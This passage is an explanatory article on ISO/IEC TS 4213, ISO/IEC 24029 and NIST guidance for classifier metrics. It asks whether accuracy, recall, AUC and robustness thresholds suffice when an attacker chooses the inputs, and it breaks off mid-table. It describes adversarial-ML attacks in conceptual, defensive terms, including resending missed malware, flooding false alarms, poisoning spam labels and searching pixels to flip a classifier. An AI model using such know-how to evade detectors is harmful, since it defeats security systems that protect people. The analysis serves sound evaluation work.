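# Standard metrics for AI systems at ISO and NIST, and whether they suffice for security assessment

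## Accuracy, precision, recall and ROC, and what a security assessment asks

Standards bodies define metrics for AI systems so that different testers compute and report the same thing. For a classifier, a model that sorts its inputs into classes (such as malicious and harmless files), the core metrics are accuracy, precision, recall, the ROC curve and the area under that curve. They describe how often the classifier is right on a set of test data. A security assessment has to estimate how the system will fare against someone who is trying to make it fail, and it isn't obvious that the same metrics are suitable for that.

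### The two bodies and their documents

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write standards through committees of national member bodies. Their joint subcommittee on AI is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. ISO dates the subcommittee's creation to 2017 and lists the American National Standards Institute as its secretariat. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), the parent committee for information technology, SC 42 first met in April 2018, and its programme includes data, trustworthiness and the testing of AI systems.

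SC 42's documents differ in authority. ISO uses technical reports for survey data, experimental results or accounts of the state of the art, and puts no requirements in them. A technical specification (TS) covers work still under development, or for which the members cannot yet agree on a full standard. ISO publishes it for immediate use and to collect feedback, and may later turn it into an International Standard.

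A full International Standard requires more rounds of voting. ISO first sends a draft International Standard (DIS) to all its member bodies, which have three months to comment and vote. The draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members of the responsible committee approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. A final draft then goes to a two-month yes-or-no vote under the same criteria.

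The main document on classifier metrics, ISO/IEC's *Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022), is a technical specification, TS 4213. Its intended replacement, *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks*, was still a draft international standard (DIS) circulating among members in June 2026. Anyone citing "the ISO standard" for accuracy or recall at that time was therefore citing a specification or a draft.

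The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, publishes its AI documents as guidance. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* is for voluntary use. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, states in a footnote that its guidance does not have the force of law. ISO standards are also voluntary, unless a law or contract requires a company to follow them.

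### The confusion matrix

An invented example will serve for all the metrics. A malware detector scans 10,000 files, of which 100 are malicious. It flags 90 of the malicious files and misses 10. It also flags 99 of the 9,900 harmless files. "Positive" here means malicious, so a true positive is a malicious file that the detector flagged and a false negative is one that it let through. The confusion matrix is the table of the four counts:

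| | Malicious (100) | Harmless (9,900) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 90 true positives (TP) | 99 false positives (FP) |
| Not flagged | 10 false negatives (FN) | 9,801 true negatives (TN) |

The usual measures are ratios of these counts. The definitions below come from TS 4213, which the Bureau of Indian Standards republished as an Indian standard, *Assessment of Machine Learning Classification Performance* (2023).

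| Measure | Formula | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + TN + FN) | 9,891 / 10,000 = 98.91% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 90 / 189 = 47.6% |
| Recall (true positive rate) | TP / (TP + FN) | 90 / 100 = 90% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 99 / 9,900 = 1% |
| F1 score | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 180 / 289 = 62.3% |

Accuracy is the share of all files that the detector classified correctly, and it is close to useless in this example. Of the 9,891 correct answers, 9,801 are harmless files that the detector left alone. A detector that never flags anything would classify all 9,900 harmless files correctly and score 99.0%, slightly better than the working detector's 98.9%, but its recall would be zero. TS 4213 warns testers not to compare models by accuracy unless the classes are reasonably balanced.

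Precision and recall are narrower measures. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, which matters to the analyst who has to open all 189 flagged files, more than half of them harmless. Recall is the share of malicious files caught, and it matters more to whoever receives the ten malicious files that were missed. The false positive rate is based on the same false alarms as precision but divides them by the number of harmless files, so a rate of 1%, which sounds small, can go with a precision under one half.

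The gap arises because recall and the false positive rate each use a single column of the matrix, while accuracy and precision use both. Recall and the false positive rate therefore don't change with the mix of malicious and harmless files, as long as the detector treats each kind as before. Accuracy and precision depend on the base rate, which is the share of positives among all the cases the system processes (here 1%). Precision would fall further if malware were rarer.

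The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that is closer to the lower of the two. Its formula leaves out true negatives, so correctly passing the thousands of easy harmless files does not raise the score, and the detector that never flags anything scores zero. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, although a missed attack and a false alarm may not do equal harm.

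### Moving the threshold

Most detectors compute a score for each file and flag the file if the score reaches some threshold. The counts above therefore belong to one setting of one dial. Suppose the scores run from 0 to 1 and the threshold was 0.5. A stricter and a looser setting might give this:

| Threshold | Malicious files caught | False alarms | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
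| 0.8 | 70 | 10 | 70% | 0.1% | 87.5% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 99 | 90% | 1% | 47.6% |
| 0.2 | 98 | 990 | 98% | 10% | 9.0% |

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis, over all thresholds. It starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that the detector flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where it flags everything. The three rows of the table are three points on this curve. A good detector's curve rises almost vertically before it bends to the right.

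The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the curve in a single number, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counted as half. This follows from how the curve is drawn. As the threshold drops past the files one at a time, starting from the highest score, each malicious file raises the curve by 1/100 and each harmless file moves it right by 1/9,900. The height of the curve at each harmless file is the share of malicious files that scored higher than that file. The area is the sum of these heights, each multiplied by 1/9,900. It is therefore the average, over all harmless files, of the share of malicious files ranked above them, which equals the probability of ranking a random pair correctly.

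Joining the three invented points and the two corners with straight lines gives an AUC of about 0.983. This means the detector correctly ranks about 98.3% of the 990,000 possible pairs of one malicious and one harmless file. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

AUC is convenient for comparing models because it does not require choosing a threshold, but a deployed detector has to run at one. That threshold and the two error rates it produces are the detector's operating point. Two detectors with the same AUC can have quite different error rates at their operating points.

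### An attacker who chooses the input

All these figures are averages over a fixed sample. A recall of 90% means that the detector has a 90% chance of flagging a malicious file drawn at random from the test set. That is a sensible forecast for files that arrive in the same way, with nobody selecting them.

An attacker chooses which files to send, so one who finds any of the ten missed files can send it again, to the same target or to a thousand others, and the unchanged detector will let it through every time. The confusion matrix and the 90% recall in the test report stay the same. Adding a thousand copies of that file to the sample would lower recall to 90 out of 1,100, or 8.2%, for the same detector. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) calls this the "test set attack", and any system with a test error above zero is open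 to it. The attacker does not need to understand machine learning or change the file.

An attacker can also exploit false positives by finding one of the 99 harmless files that set off an alarm and sending 10,000 copies of it. Precision then falls from 47.6% to under 1%, because only 90 of the more than 10,000 alarms are real detections. *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (Xiong, Buffett and colleagues, 2021) describes this as an attack on availability, in which alerts become so frequent that people ignore them or the flood disrupts the operation altogether. A false positive rate of 1% on ordinary traffic does not limit how many false alarms an attacker can cause.

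Biggio, Fumera and Roli, in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017, first appeared in 2014), trace the problem to a usually unstated assumption in ordinary evaluation that the data a classifier meets in operation will follow the same distribution as the data its designers collected. Resampling methods such as cross-validation, which repeatedly split one dataset into training and test parts, rely on the same assumption, so running them more carefully does not help. An adversary who reacts to the classifier changes the distribution in a direction the designers cannot easily predict. Biggio and colleagues conclude that security evaluation cannot follow the classical procedure.

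A defender can add the missed file to the training data and retrain, which works against that file. Whether this works in general depends on who moves first, as Gilmer and colleagues point out. If the attacker has to settle on a method before seeing the defender's model, the method produces a fixed distribution of inputs, and the defender has the advantage because they can collect samples from it and train on them. If the attacker builds each input from the parameters of the finished model, there is no fixed distribution to learn, because the attacks change whenever the model does.

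The second kind of opponent is an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack against it. Early in the research on image classifiers, several groups proposed ways to detect manipulated images by their statistical traces. Their tests implicitly assumed that the attacker chose the attack before the detector was in place. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Carlini and Wagner then broke many of these detectors by designing attacks specifically to evade them.

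### Threat models

How useful the 90% figure is therefore depends on the attacker. A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do, which Biggio and colleagues call goal, knowledge and capability.

In the malware example, the attacker's chance of success depends on how many attempts he gets, even though the detector and its confusion matrix stay the same. Assume he has a supply of malicious files like those in the test set, each with an independent 10% chance of getting past the detector. If he can send only one file, he succeeds 10% of the time, and recall describes the situation well. If he can send fifty and needs only one to get through, his chance is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. If he has his own copy of the detector, he can test the fifty files privately and send only one that passes, so the defender receives a single file and no warning.

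Researchers conventionally classify attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system. In Xiong and colleagues' terms, a white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and parameters. A grey-box attacker typically knows the features and the architecture but has neither the training data nor the trained parameters. A black-box attacker has no exact information about the system but may be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs. Xiong and colleagues note that even a black-box attacker usually knows something, such as that a car's sign-recognition system looks at pictures of road signs.

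Capability includes the limits on what the attacker may submit, which are easy to get wrong. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, usually slightly, so that the model gets it wrong. The best-known cases are photographs with changes too small for a person to see. Gilmer and colleagues prefer a wider definition that covers any input an attacker has "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake", because they doubt that real attackers care much about keeping changes small. One of their examples is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past an automated copyright filter. He can crop the picture or film a television screen, because his viewers will tolerate the changes as long as they can watch the match. A malware author needs the altered program to still do its damage, but it doesn't have to resemble any earlier file. A test that allows only invisible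 changes would miss what both attackers are likely to do.

The attacker's goal determines which part of the system they attack. An attack on inputs leaves the trained model unchanged and feeds it something it will misjudge, like the resent file. An attack on training data corrupts the examples the model learns from, so the fault is already there when testing begins. An attack on confidentiality extracts information about the model or the data behind it, and can succeed without causing any misclassifications.

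Biggio and colleagues keep the standard formulas but apply them to data that simulate an attack. They define an adversary, work out the best attack available to her, build training and test sets that reflect that attack, and compute an ordinary performance measure on them. They tried this on spam filtering, biometric authentication and network intrusion detection. The result depends on how the adversary is defined, because an attack that nobody thought to simulate has no effect on it. They therefore want designers to make as few assumptions as is realistic about what can be kept secret from the attacker.

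## ISO/IEC 4213: how classification performance is to be measured

Biggio and colleagues kept the ordinary formulas and changed the data they applied them to. The main ISO document on classifiers, ISO/IEC TS 4213 (published October 2022), also starts with data. Four pages on how to collect, split and label samples come before any instructions on metrics.

SC 42 wrote ISO/IEC 4213 so that people could check the claims developers make about new models. One of its examples is a model that reaches 97.8% accuracy on a dataset where the best existing model reaches 96.2%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the developers chose the test data, how many samples they had and how they processed them beforehand.

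In ISO documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. TS 4213 contains fewer than ten "shall" statements, most of them about keeping comparisons fair. Testers must use the same test data for every model they compare, keep test samples out of the training data, and keep the evaluation environment unchanged during the test. Nearly everything else is a recommendation, including the closing list of things to report. A security evaluator is therefore mostly free to choose whether to add attacks to the test.

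### The process and the controls on data

The process has five steps. Someone evaluating the malware detector from the previous section would determine the task (binary classification), specify the metrics that follow from it, prepare the data and run the evaluation, collect the detector's output for each file, and generate the results. None of the steps involves asking who might want the detector to fail, so a security evaluator would have to write the threat model before starting.

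Most of the controls guard against inflated results. Developers usually try many settings of a model (its hyperparameters, such as the learning rate) and keep the best. If they choose the settings by their score on the test set, that score overstates the model's performance, because they chose the settings to suit those particular samples. TS 4213 therefore forbids using any information from the test set for tuning, and developers who need labelled data for tuning take it from a separate validation set.

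Cross-validation trains and tests a new model for each split of the data. Developers then typically release a final model trained on all the data, which cross-validation did not test. SC 42 calls extrapolating from the cross-validation score to this final model a rough approximation.

Leakage happens when a model can use information in testing that it won't have in production. SC 42's example is a classifier that separates native from non-native Spanish speakers, tested on several recordings of each person. If one person's recordings appear in both the training and test data, the model can recognize the voice and output the label it learned for that person. The measured accuracy is then too high, even though the two sets share no recording and so satisfy the rule against overlapping samples. Splitting the data by person prevents this, because all of a person's recordings go into the same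 set.

A channel effect is a trace of how someone collected the data. If all the cat pictures in a dataset are high-resolution and all the dog pictures are low-resolution, a classifier can learn to tell cats from dogs by resolution. Controlling for channel effects has some security value, although SC 42 presents it only as a matter of data quality. An attacker who discovered the shortcut could get a cat classified as a dog by shrinking the picture, and a tester who balances resolution across the classes would find the weakness before the attacker did.

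Preprocessing calls for more caution in a security test than TS 4213 suggests, because removing outliers may remove the attacks. The specification lists outlier removal as an ordinary example of preprocessing and mainly addresses the risk that the choice of preprocessing might favour one model over another.

Ground truth means the correct labels. SC 42 suggests checking how much the annotators agree, for instance with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce. This correction matters a lot when positives are rare. Suppose two analysts label the same 100 files, and each marks one file as malicious, but not the same one. They agree on 98 files. Two people who each marked 1% of files at random would agree on 98.02% of files on average, so kappa is slightly below zero and the labels are worthless for identifying malware. Kappa doesn't detect deliberate mislabelling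 if the annotators all mislabel in the same way.

### Measures for two classes

For binary tasks, TS 4213 uses the confusion matrix and the ratios already described, and adds a way to weight them. The Fβ score generalizes F1:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

A β above 1 gives more weight to recall and a β below 1 gives more to precision. The malware detector, with 47.6% precision and 90% recall, has an F1 of 62.3%, an F2 of 76.4% and an F0.5 of 52.6%. The evaluator has to decide how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm, and the score depends heavily on that decision.

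The accompanying explanation that "more true positives are detected" as precision increases is misleading. In the malware example, the stricter threshold raised precision from 47.6% to 87.5% but reduced the number of malicious files detected from 90 to 70.

SC 42's advice on curves is better. It considers the area under the ROC curve poorly suited to unbalanced data and recommends the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall across all thresholds. An example ROC curve in Annex B of TS 4213 can show why. The first three columns below come from the annex, and the last two are calculated from them for two base rates.

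| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Precision if 50% are positive | Precision if 1% are positive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 18% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 68% | 2% | 97.1% | 25.6% |
| 0.7 | 75% | 3% | 96.2% | 20.2% |
| 0.3 | 96% | 14% | 87.3% | 6.5% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 59% | 62.9% | 1.7% |

The ROC curve is the same for both base rates, with an area of about 0.96 if straight lines join the points. The precision-recall curve is good when half the cases are positive and much worse when 1% are. At the threshold of 0.3, about seven in eight alarms are real at the higher base rate and about one in fifteen at the lower.

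The precision-recall curve depends on the mix of cases in the test set. If a tester collects equal numbers of malicious and harmless files for convenience, the curve will overstate the detector's precision in settings where malware is rare.

TS 4213 also includes the cumulative response curve and the lift curve, which show teams with limited time how well a detector performs for a given number of alarms. The malware detector flags 189 of 10,000 files, or 1.89%, and catches 90% of the malware. Flagging the same number of files at random would catch 1.89% of the malware on average. The lift is the ratio of these two catch rates, about 48.

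According to TS 4213, a higher area under either the ROC or the precision-recall curve indicates "more robust performance". This could mislead a security reader, because "robust" here only means better on the test data, not able to maintain performance under any circumstances, which is the ISO sense of robustness.

### Several classes and several labels

With three or more classes, the evaluator can compute precision, recall and F1 for each class by treating that class as positive and all the others as negative. The difficulty is in combining them. Annex A of TS 4213 works through an invented classifier with three classes and 4,964 samples:

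| Class | Samples | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 436 | 70.9% | 91.7% | 80.0% |
| B | 4,305 | 95.8% | 88.3% | 91.9% |
| C | 223 | 15.0% | 29.1% | 19.8% |

The macro-average is the plain mean of the three F1 scores, 63.9%. The weighted average weights each class by its size and is 87.6%, because class B dominates. The micro-average adds up the true positives, false positives and false negatives of all classes before computing a single F1, which gives 85.9%. When every sample has exactly one label, the micro-average equals overall accuracy, since each mistake is a false positive for one class and a false negative for another.

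Suppose class C is the attacks. The classifier misses 71% of them, yet an evaluator could still report 87.6% and cite a TS 4213 formula for it. SC 42 requires testers to explain their choice of average, and describes the macro-average as the right one when all classes matter equally. But the macro-average would still be 63.9% if A or B were the weak class instead of C, so a security evaluator needs the row for the attack class itself.

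In multi-label tasks, one sample can have several labels. SC 42 gives the example of a text with three of six possible labels: "hostile", "opinion" and "disinformation". If a model finds the first two but misses "disinformation", one of six label decisions is wrong, so the Hamming loss is 1/6. The Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels in both the true and predicted sets by the number in either, is 2/3. The exact match ratio counts the whole text as an error. All three results would be the same if the model had missed "opinion" instead, although someone spreading disinformation cares only whether the model misses "disinformation".

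### Whether 97.8% is better than 96.2%

TS 4213 requires testers who make performance claims to account for the number and distribution of their test samples. They should also report which significance tests they ran, or that they ran none. A significance test estimates how often chance would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one if the models were equally good.

Take the 97.8% and 96.2% models and assume that each classified its own independent random sample of 500 cases. The new model made 11 errors and the old one 19. Pooled, that is 30 errors in 1,000 cases, a rate of 3%. If both models really had this error rate, the standard error of the difference between them would be

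√(0.03 × 0.97 × (1/500 + 1/500)) = 1.08 percentage points.

The observed difference of 1.6 points is 1.48 standard errors. Two equally good models would differ by at least this much about 14% of the time, so the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level. Its 95% confidence interval is about −0.5 to 3.7 points. With the same two percentages, the difference would become significant at roughly 900 samples per model.

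TS 4213 requires all models in a comparison to be tested on the same data, which calls for a paired test such as McNemar's rather than a test for separate samples. McNemar's test counts only the cases where one model is right and the other is wrong, so the result on 500 shared samples depends on how many errors the models have in common. If the new model's 11 errors are all among the old model's 19, the models disagree on 8 cases and the new one is right every time. The exact version of the test then gives a p-value of 0.8%, which is good evidence of improvement. If they share no errors, they disagree on 30 cases, the new model is right on 19 of them, and the p-value is 20%. The difference is significant at the 5% level only if the models share at least nine errors, and the two accuracy figures don't show how many they share.

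The disagreements also matter for security. In the case with no shared errors, the new model has fixed 19 mistakes and introduced 11. Its accuracy is higher, but an attacker who gave up on the old model may find one of the 11 new mistakes to exploit. McNemar's test weighs these 11 against the 19 that were fixed.

Clause 7 also describes the paired t-test, for comparing two models, and analysis of variance, for three or more. Both assume normally distributed results. The Wilcoxon and Kruskal-Wallis tests, which are based on ranks, are alternatives for data that don't meet this assumption. SC 42 warns against using the t-test with k-fold cross-validation, because the training sets overlap and so the results are not independent. It recommends a method by Thomas Dietterich in which the tester splits the data into halves five times, training on each half and testing on the other. It also acknowledges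 that researchers have not settled which test is best in which situation.

Running many tests makes false discoveries more likely. Someone who compares a classifier with 20 equally good rivals, using independent tests at the 5% level, has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one significant difference by chance. TS 4213 offers two corrections. The one it calls Bonferroni is Holm's refinement of that method, which starts with the smallest p-value and relaxes the criterion step by step.

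### What testers should report

The reporting clause of TS 4213 recommends giving the source, size and composition of the training and test data, the steps taken against bias, the origin and reliability of the labels, the hardware and software, and some measure of the computation required. It also recommends publishing the counts of correct and incorrect classifications at representative operating points. These counts are the most useful item for a security reader, because a buyer can use them to rebuild the confusion matrix and calculate precision for the base rate in their own organization, which they can't do from an AUC.

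The list omits the testers' assumptions about attackers, so readers of a report that follows every recommendation might still not know whether anyone tried to fool the model.

### Representative data and attackers

According to TS 4213, test data "should be representative of the intended use of the system". This is right for ordinary performance. If the test cases are a random sample of what the system will encounter, the test error rate estimates the error rate in use, and the uncertainty is easy to calculate. For example, an observed error rate of 1% on 10,000 cases has a margin of error of about ±0.2 percentage points.

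The estimate does not cover an attacker who resends whatever gets through, and a representative sample may not contain the input he uses. If a filter always misclassifies a kind of message that makes up one in a million of ordinary traffic, a representative test set of 10,000 messages has about a 1% chance of containing one. Leaving out such messages barely changes the estimate.

Adding past attacks to the sample is not enough, because attackers adapt to each new filter. SC 42's example of binary classification is a spam filter that learns from labels supplied by email recipients. Spammers can corrupt those labels by opening accounts and marking their own messages as wanted. TS 4213 does not discuss this possibility, or mention attacks, adversaries or security anywhere in its text.

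The standard doesn't prohibit testing with attacks either. Its guidance on avoiding sampling bias has an exception for "specific goal-relevant reasons", and according to another clause, testers may need several datasets for different contexts. An evaluator could therefore compute the same measures on one representative dataset and one made of attacks, but should keep the results separate. If the malware detector catches 90 of 100 ordinary malicious files and 20 of 100 that an attacker has modified, the pooled recall of 55% describes neither situation, and the tester could move it anywhere between 20% and 90% by changing the mix.

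The requirement to test every model on the same data is a bigger obstacle, and this one is mandatory ("shall"). Files that an adaptive attacker designed to evade detector A may not evade detector B, so testing both on those files can make B look safer than it is. A fair comparison would attack each detector separately, and the two would then face different files. Perhaps an evaluator could argue that the "test data" are the original files, and that both detectors face the same originals, attack method and number of attempts. That reading seems sensible, but no wording in TS 4213 supports it. SC 42 covers altered inputs in a separate series, ISO/IEC 24029, where testers can use the 4213 measures to compute how far performance drops.

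### The successor

The planned replacement, DIS 4213, covers regression (predicting a number), clustering (grouping unlabelled data) and recommendation as well as classification. The project was at the pre-draft stage in July 2024, and ISO/IEC registered the draft on 29 May 2026. The German standards institute, DIN, gives the draft an edition date of July 2026 and lists the responsible group as ISO/IEC SC 42's working group 5, which handles the computational characteristics of AI systems.

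ISO/IEC's public scope statement is one sentence about methods for measuring the performance of AI models on the four kinds of task. It doesn't mention adversarial conditions, so it's unclear whether the draft itself covers them. This matters more now that the scope is wider, because sellers have a motive to manipulate a system that recommends products.

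## ISO/IEC 24029: how the robustness of neural networks is to be measured

ISO/IEC 24029 covers how a model's test results change when conditions depart from the normal use covered by TS 4213, for instance when images become noisy or someone alters them to fool the model. The series applies only to neural networks, models made of layers of simple connected units. Its three parts differ in authority. Part 1 (2021) is a technical report, Part 2 (2023) is a full International Standard, and Part 3, which contains most of the instructions for testers, was still a draft in June 2026.

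### Robustness as part of reliability

ISO/IEC 25059 is a quality model for AI systems, a list of characteristics, such as reliability and security, that developers and buyers can use to judge a system. In this model, robustness is a sub-characteristic of reliability (ISO/IEC, 2023, introduction to Part 2).

Security is a separate category. arc42, a software architecture project, summarizes it as protecting data so that people and other systems have only the access they are authorized to have. Someone who alters a photograph so that a classifier mislabels it gains no access to anything, so under this definition the attack counts against the system's reliability rather than its security. That is defensible, since attacks, bad weather and worn sensors can all cause wrong answers, but grouping them together may tempt testers to treat them all alike.

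ISO/IEC is preparing a second edition of the quality model, which it listed in June 2026 as a draft on which voting had closed. The European version, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025), has a listed publication date of July 2027. ISO/IEC is also revising TS 25058, the companion document with measures for each characteristic.

### Part 1: the usual metrics, computed twice

In Part 1, ISO/IEC (2021) calls a system robust if it performs as well as usual in all conditions. No test can cover all conditions, so evaluators first have to state a narrower goal. "Robust to inputs unlike the training data" is still too vague, because a network may perform well on unusual pictures from its own field and fail completely on pictures from another.

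Part 1 sorts the methods into three groups. Statistical methods measure performance on chosen datasets, formal methods prove mathematically that a property holds over a whole range of inputs, and empirical methods rely on field trials and expert judgement. In practice each covers only some aspects of robustness, and evaluators combine them.

The statistical metrics for classifiers include accuracy, precision, recall, the ROC curve and the area under it, with the same formulas as in TS 4213. To measure robustness, the tester computes them on a reference dataset and again on a dataset that represents the changed circumstances. The system counts as robust if the drop in performance is "sufficiently low".

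The result depends heavily on which metric the tester compares. Take the malware detector from the first section, which flags files that score 0.5 or more, and suppose that a change in file format lowers every file's score by 0.3. (The lowest scores may go below zero.) The detector now flags only the files that used to score at least 0.8:

| Measure | Before | After | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
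| AUC | 0.983 | 0.983 | none |
| Accuracy | 98.91% | 99.60% | +0.69 |
| Precision | 47.6% | 87.5% | +39.9 |
| Recall | 90% | 70% | −20 |

AUC stays the same because the files are still ranked in the same order. Accuracy and precision improve because there are fewer false alarms. Only recall falls, because 20 more malicious files get through. Part 1 lists all four measures, and a tester who chose AUC, accuracy or precision would report that the detector had withstood the change.

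A performance drop is also a net figure, like the difference in accuracy between two models, so new mistakes can go unnoticed if equally many old ones disappear. Part 1 distinguishes robustness from stability, the property that outputs stay the same. A system can have either without the other. For example, a network that keeps reporting a green light after the light has turned red is stable, but its performance falls.

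In Part 1, SC 42 says that adversarial examples expose built-in errors that are hard to fix, and that the known remedies work only to a certain degree. It also doubts that testers could ever try enough variations of the input to guarantee a system's performance.

### Part 2: proofs over a range of inputs

A formal proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. ISO/IEC gives the example of a network that labels a photograph "car". The statement that altering one pixel would change the label is mathematically either true or false. The tester describes the network as a mathematical model, states the requirement, and runs a method that returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

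As an example, a very small model takes two readings, a and b, computes the score 3a − 2b, and raises an alarm if the score is above zero. For a = 0.5 and b = 0.4, the score is 0.7. If each reading may be off by up to 0.1, the worst case is a = 0.4 and b = 0.5, which gives a score of 0.2. This is still above zero, so the alarm sounds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range. If each reading may be off by up to 0.15, the worst case is a = 0.35 and b = 0.55, which gives a score of −0.05, and the tester has a counterexample. Real networks have far more inputs and many non-linear steps, so the methods can be slow or end without an answer.

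Part 2 covers four properties that a tester might want to prove. ISO/IEC (2023) recommends stability for classification and other decisions. For example, a classifier might be required to keep labelling a car in a photograph as "car" when the image is rotated by up to 5 degrees. The tester can check a range like this one, or look for the largest range over which the label stays the same.

Sensitivity is how much the output changes when the input changes, and it suits networks that predict numbers. For example, a network that estimates how many hours an engine has left might be required never to change its estimate by more than ten hours when the measured temperature changes by one degree.

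Relevance concerns which inputs affect the output most. A tester could check whether a network recognizes a vehicle by its wheels. If the most important pixels are in the background, the network may have learned a shortcut that an attacker could exploit. Experts can disagree about the right order of importance, so the comparison protocol should include a way to settle disputes, such as a vote.

Reachability applies to systems that act repeatedly, where each action affects the next input. For a network that steers aircraft away from each other, the tester would try to prove that no sequence of its actions ends in a collision. The proof requires a model of the surroundings and covers a hostile pilot only if that model includes one.

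A stability proof is valuable for security because it holds no matter who chose the input. Within the proven range, an attacker can do no more harm than random noise. Most such proofs are local, however, so each covers only one test image. The proof for the image of the car also covers only the stated change, and an attacker might instead rotate the image by 6 degrees or put a sticker on the car. Testers can at least measure the share of test images that have both a correct answer and a proof. This share, called certified accuracy, is a common measure for image classifiers.

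### Draft Part 3: thresholds that the organisation chooses

Part 3 covers statistical methods. Voting on the draft closed on 28 April 2026, and ISO/IEC still listed it as a draft in June. The wording, including the clause on attacks, could change before publication. The description below is based on the text of 8 December 2025.

That draft has many more requirements than TS 4213. ISO/IEC (2025) proposes that an organisation must define the system's intended domain and identify and document the risks to its robustness. It should also name the perturbations, or changes to the input, that the system has to withstand. Developers of a self-driving car might start with the places where it will drive and work down to weather, lighting and road surfaces, or start with failures in the field and work up. The organisation must then test each perturbation separately where possible, as well as meaningful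 combinations. Once the system is in use, the organisation must regularly collect new data and check it against the same thresholds.

The organisation sets those thresholds itself before the assessment and must justify them in its documentation. SC 42 gives no figures, but tells organisations to consider the task, the domain, the use case and existing good practice. A company that has not set a threshold at the start of a project must do so during development, "considering a baseline performance evaluation". This is practical, since a team can hardly know in advance what is achievable, but it also allows developers to choose the threshold after seeing how well the system performs.

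The draft describes three measures with pass-or-fail thresholds. The first, taken from Part 1, is the drop in performance. If the drop is below the threshold, the system "shall be considered robust" for that property. With a threshold of five points, a classifier that falls from 99% to 93% accuracy fails, while one that falls from 80% to 76% passes, although the first is more accurate before and after. A tester can avoid this by also setting a minimum performance under the changed conditions.

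When attacks are rare, a limit on the drop in accuracy may be impossible to exceed. Suppose an attacker modifies all 100 malicious files in the malware example so that none sets off an alarm. Accuracy falls from 98.91% to 98.01%, a drop of 0.9 points, so the detector passes the five-point test without catching any malicious files. It would fail the same test on recall, which drops by 90 points. SC 42 requires metrics that suit the task and refers testers to TS 4213 for them, which contains the warning about accuracy on unbalanced data.

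The second measure is the failure rate in a specific test. SC 42's examples come from CheckList, a method for testing language software by altering sentences automatically. A tester might swap neighbouring letters, or add a random web address to the end of a social media post, and count how often the output changes. For a system that rates how positive a text is, the tester might add a positive phrase and check that the rating doesn't fall. These tests need no labelled data, because they only compare two outputs of the same system. The system passes if its failure rate is below the threshold.

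The same failure rate can describe very different systems. Two spam filters might each change their answer in 3% of trials when a tester adds a random web address to a message. The first filter fails on 3% of messages whatever the address and never fails on the rest, while the second fails on every message with 3% of addresses. A spammer with one message has a 3% chance of changing the first filter's answer, however many addresses he tries, but trying 100 random addresses on the second gives him a 95% chance (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). To tell the filters apart, the tester has to try many addresses on each message and report the results per message.

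The third measure is the probability that a random perturbation violates the requirement. The system passes if this probability is below a critical value set in advance. Estimating very small probabilities directly takes many trials. If one perturbation in a million causes a failure, a tester needs about three million random trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

Multi-level splitting, one of the techniques SC 42 cites, estimates the probability of rare failures in stages. The tester generates a batch of random perturbations, keeps the tenth that bring the network closest to a wrong answer, generates new variations of those, and repeats the selection. If she needs six rounds to reach failures, the estimated probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. With 1,000 perturbations per round, this takes only several thousand trials. Unlike a formal proof, the method gives no guarantee,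 but it can find an input that makes the network fail, which may be more useful to a security evaluator than the probability.

Two further methods are only for comparing models. One estimates the smallest perturbation that could change a decision. For example, if a score is 2 units from the point where the decision changes, and it changes by at most 4 units per unit of change in the input, then an input change of less than half a unit cannot alter the decision. But the tester estimates that maximum rate from samples, which may miss inputs where the score changes faster. The other method measures the curvature of the network's outputs, on the theory that simpler outputs are more robust.

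Some of the remaining measures the draft suggests are poor evidence of robustness to attacks. According to the draft, low entropy (confident predictions) suggests robustness, but an attacker can look for inputs that the network confidently gets wrong. The draft also treats steady cross-validation results as a sign of robustness, but cross-validation assumes that future data will resemble the collected data, an assumption that Biggio and colleagues criticized.

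### Random noise and a deliberate search

An invented example shows why the choice of perturbation matters. A company allows accuracy to drop by at most five percentage points and tests a simple image classifier on 1,000 images, 950 of which it classifies correctly. The classifier adds some of an image's 10,000 pixel values, subtracts the rest, and assigns one of two classes depending on whether the total is above a fixed value. An image's margin is how far the total would have to move to change the answer.

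The tester first adds random noise by tossing a coin for each pixel to decide whether to raise or lower it by one unit. Most of these changes cancel out, so the total moves by an amount with a standard deviation of √10,000, or 100 units. She then uses her knowledge of every pixel's sign to move each one by one unit in the direction that favours the wrong answer. These changes all add up, and the total moves by 10,000 units.

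Suppose the 950 correctly classified images have these margins:

| Margin | Images | Effect of random noise | Effect of the deliberate search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 400 units | 20 | Some answers may change | All answers change |
| 400 to 9,999 units | 600 | Almost certainly none change | All answers change |
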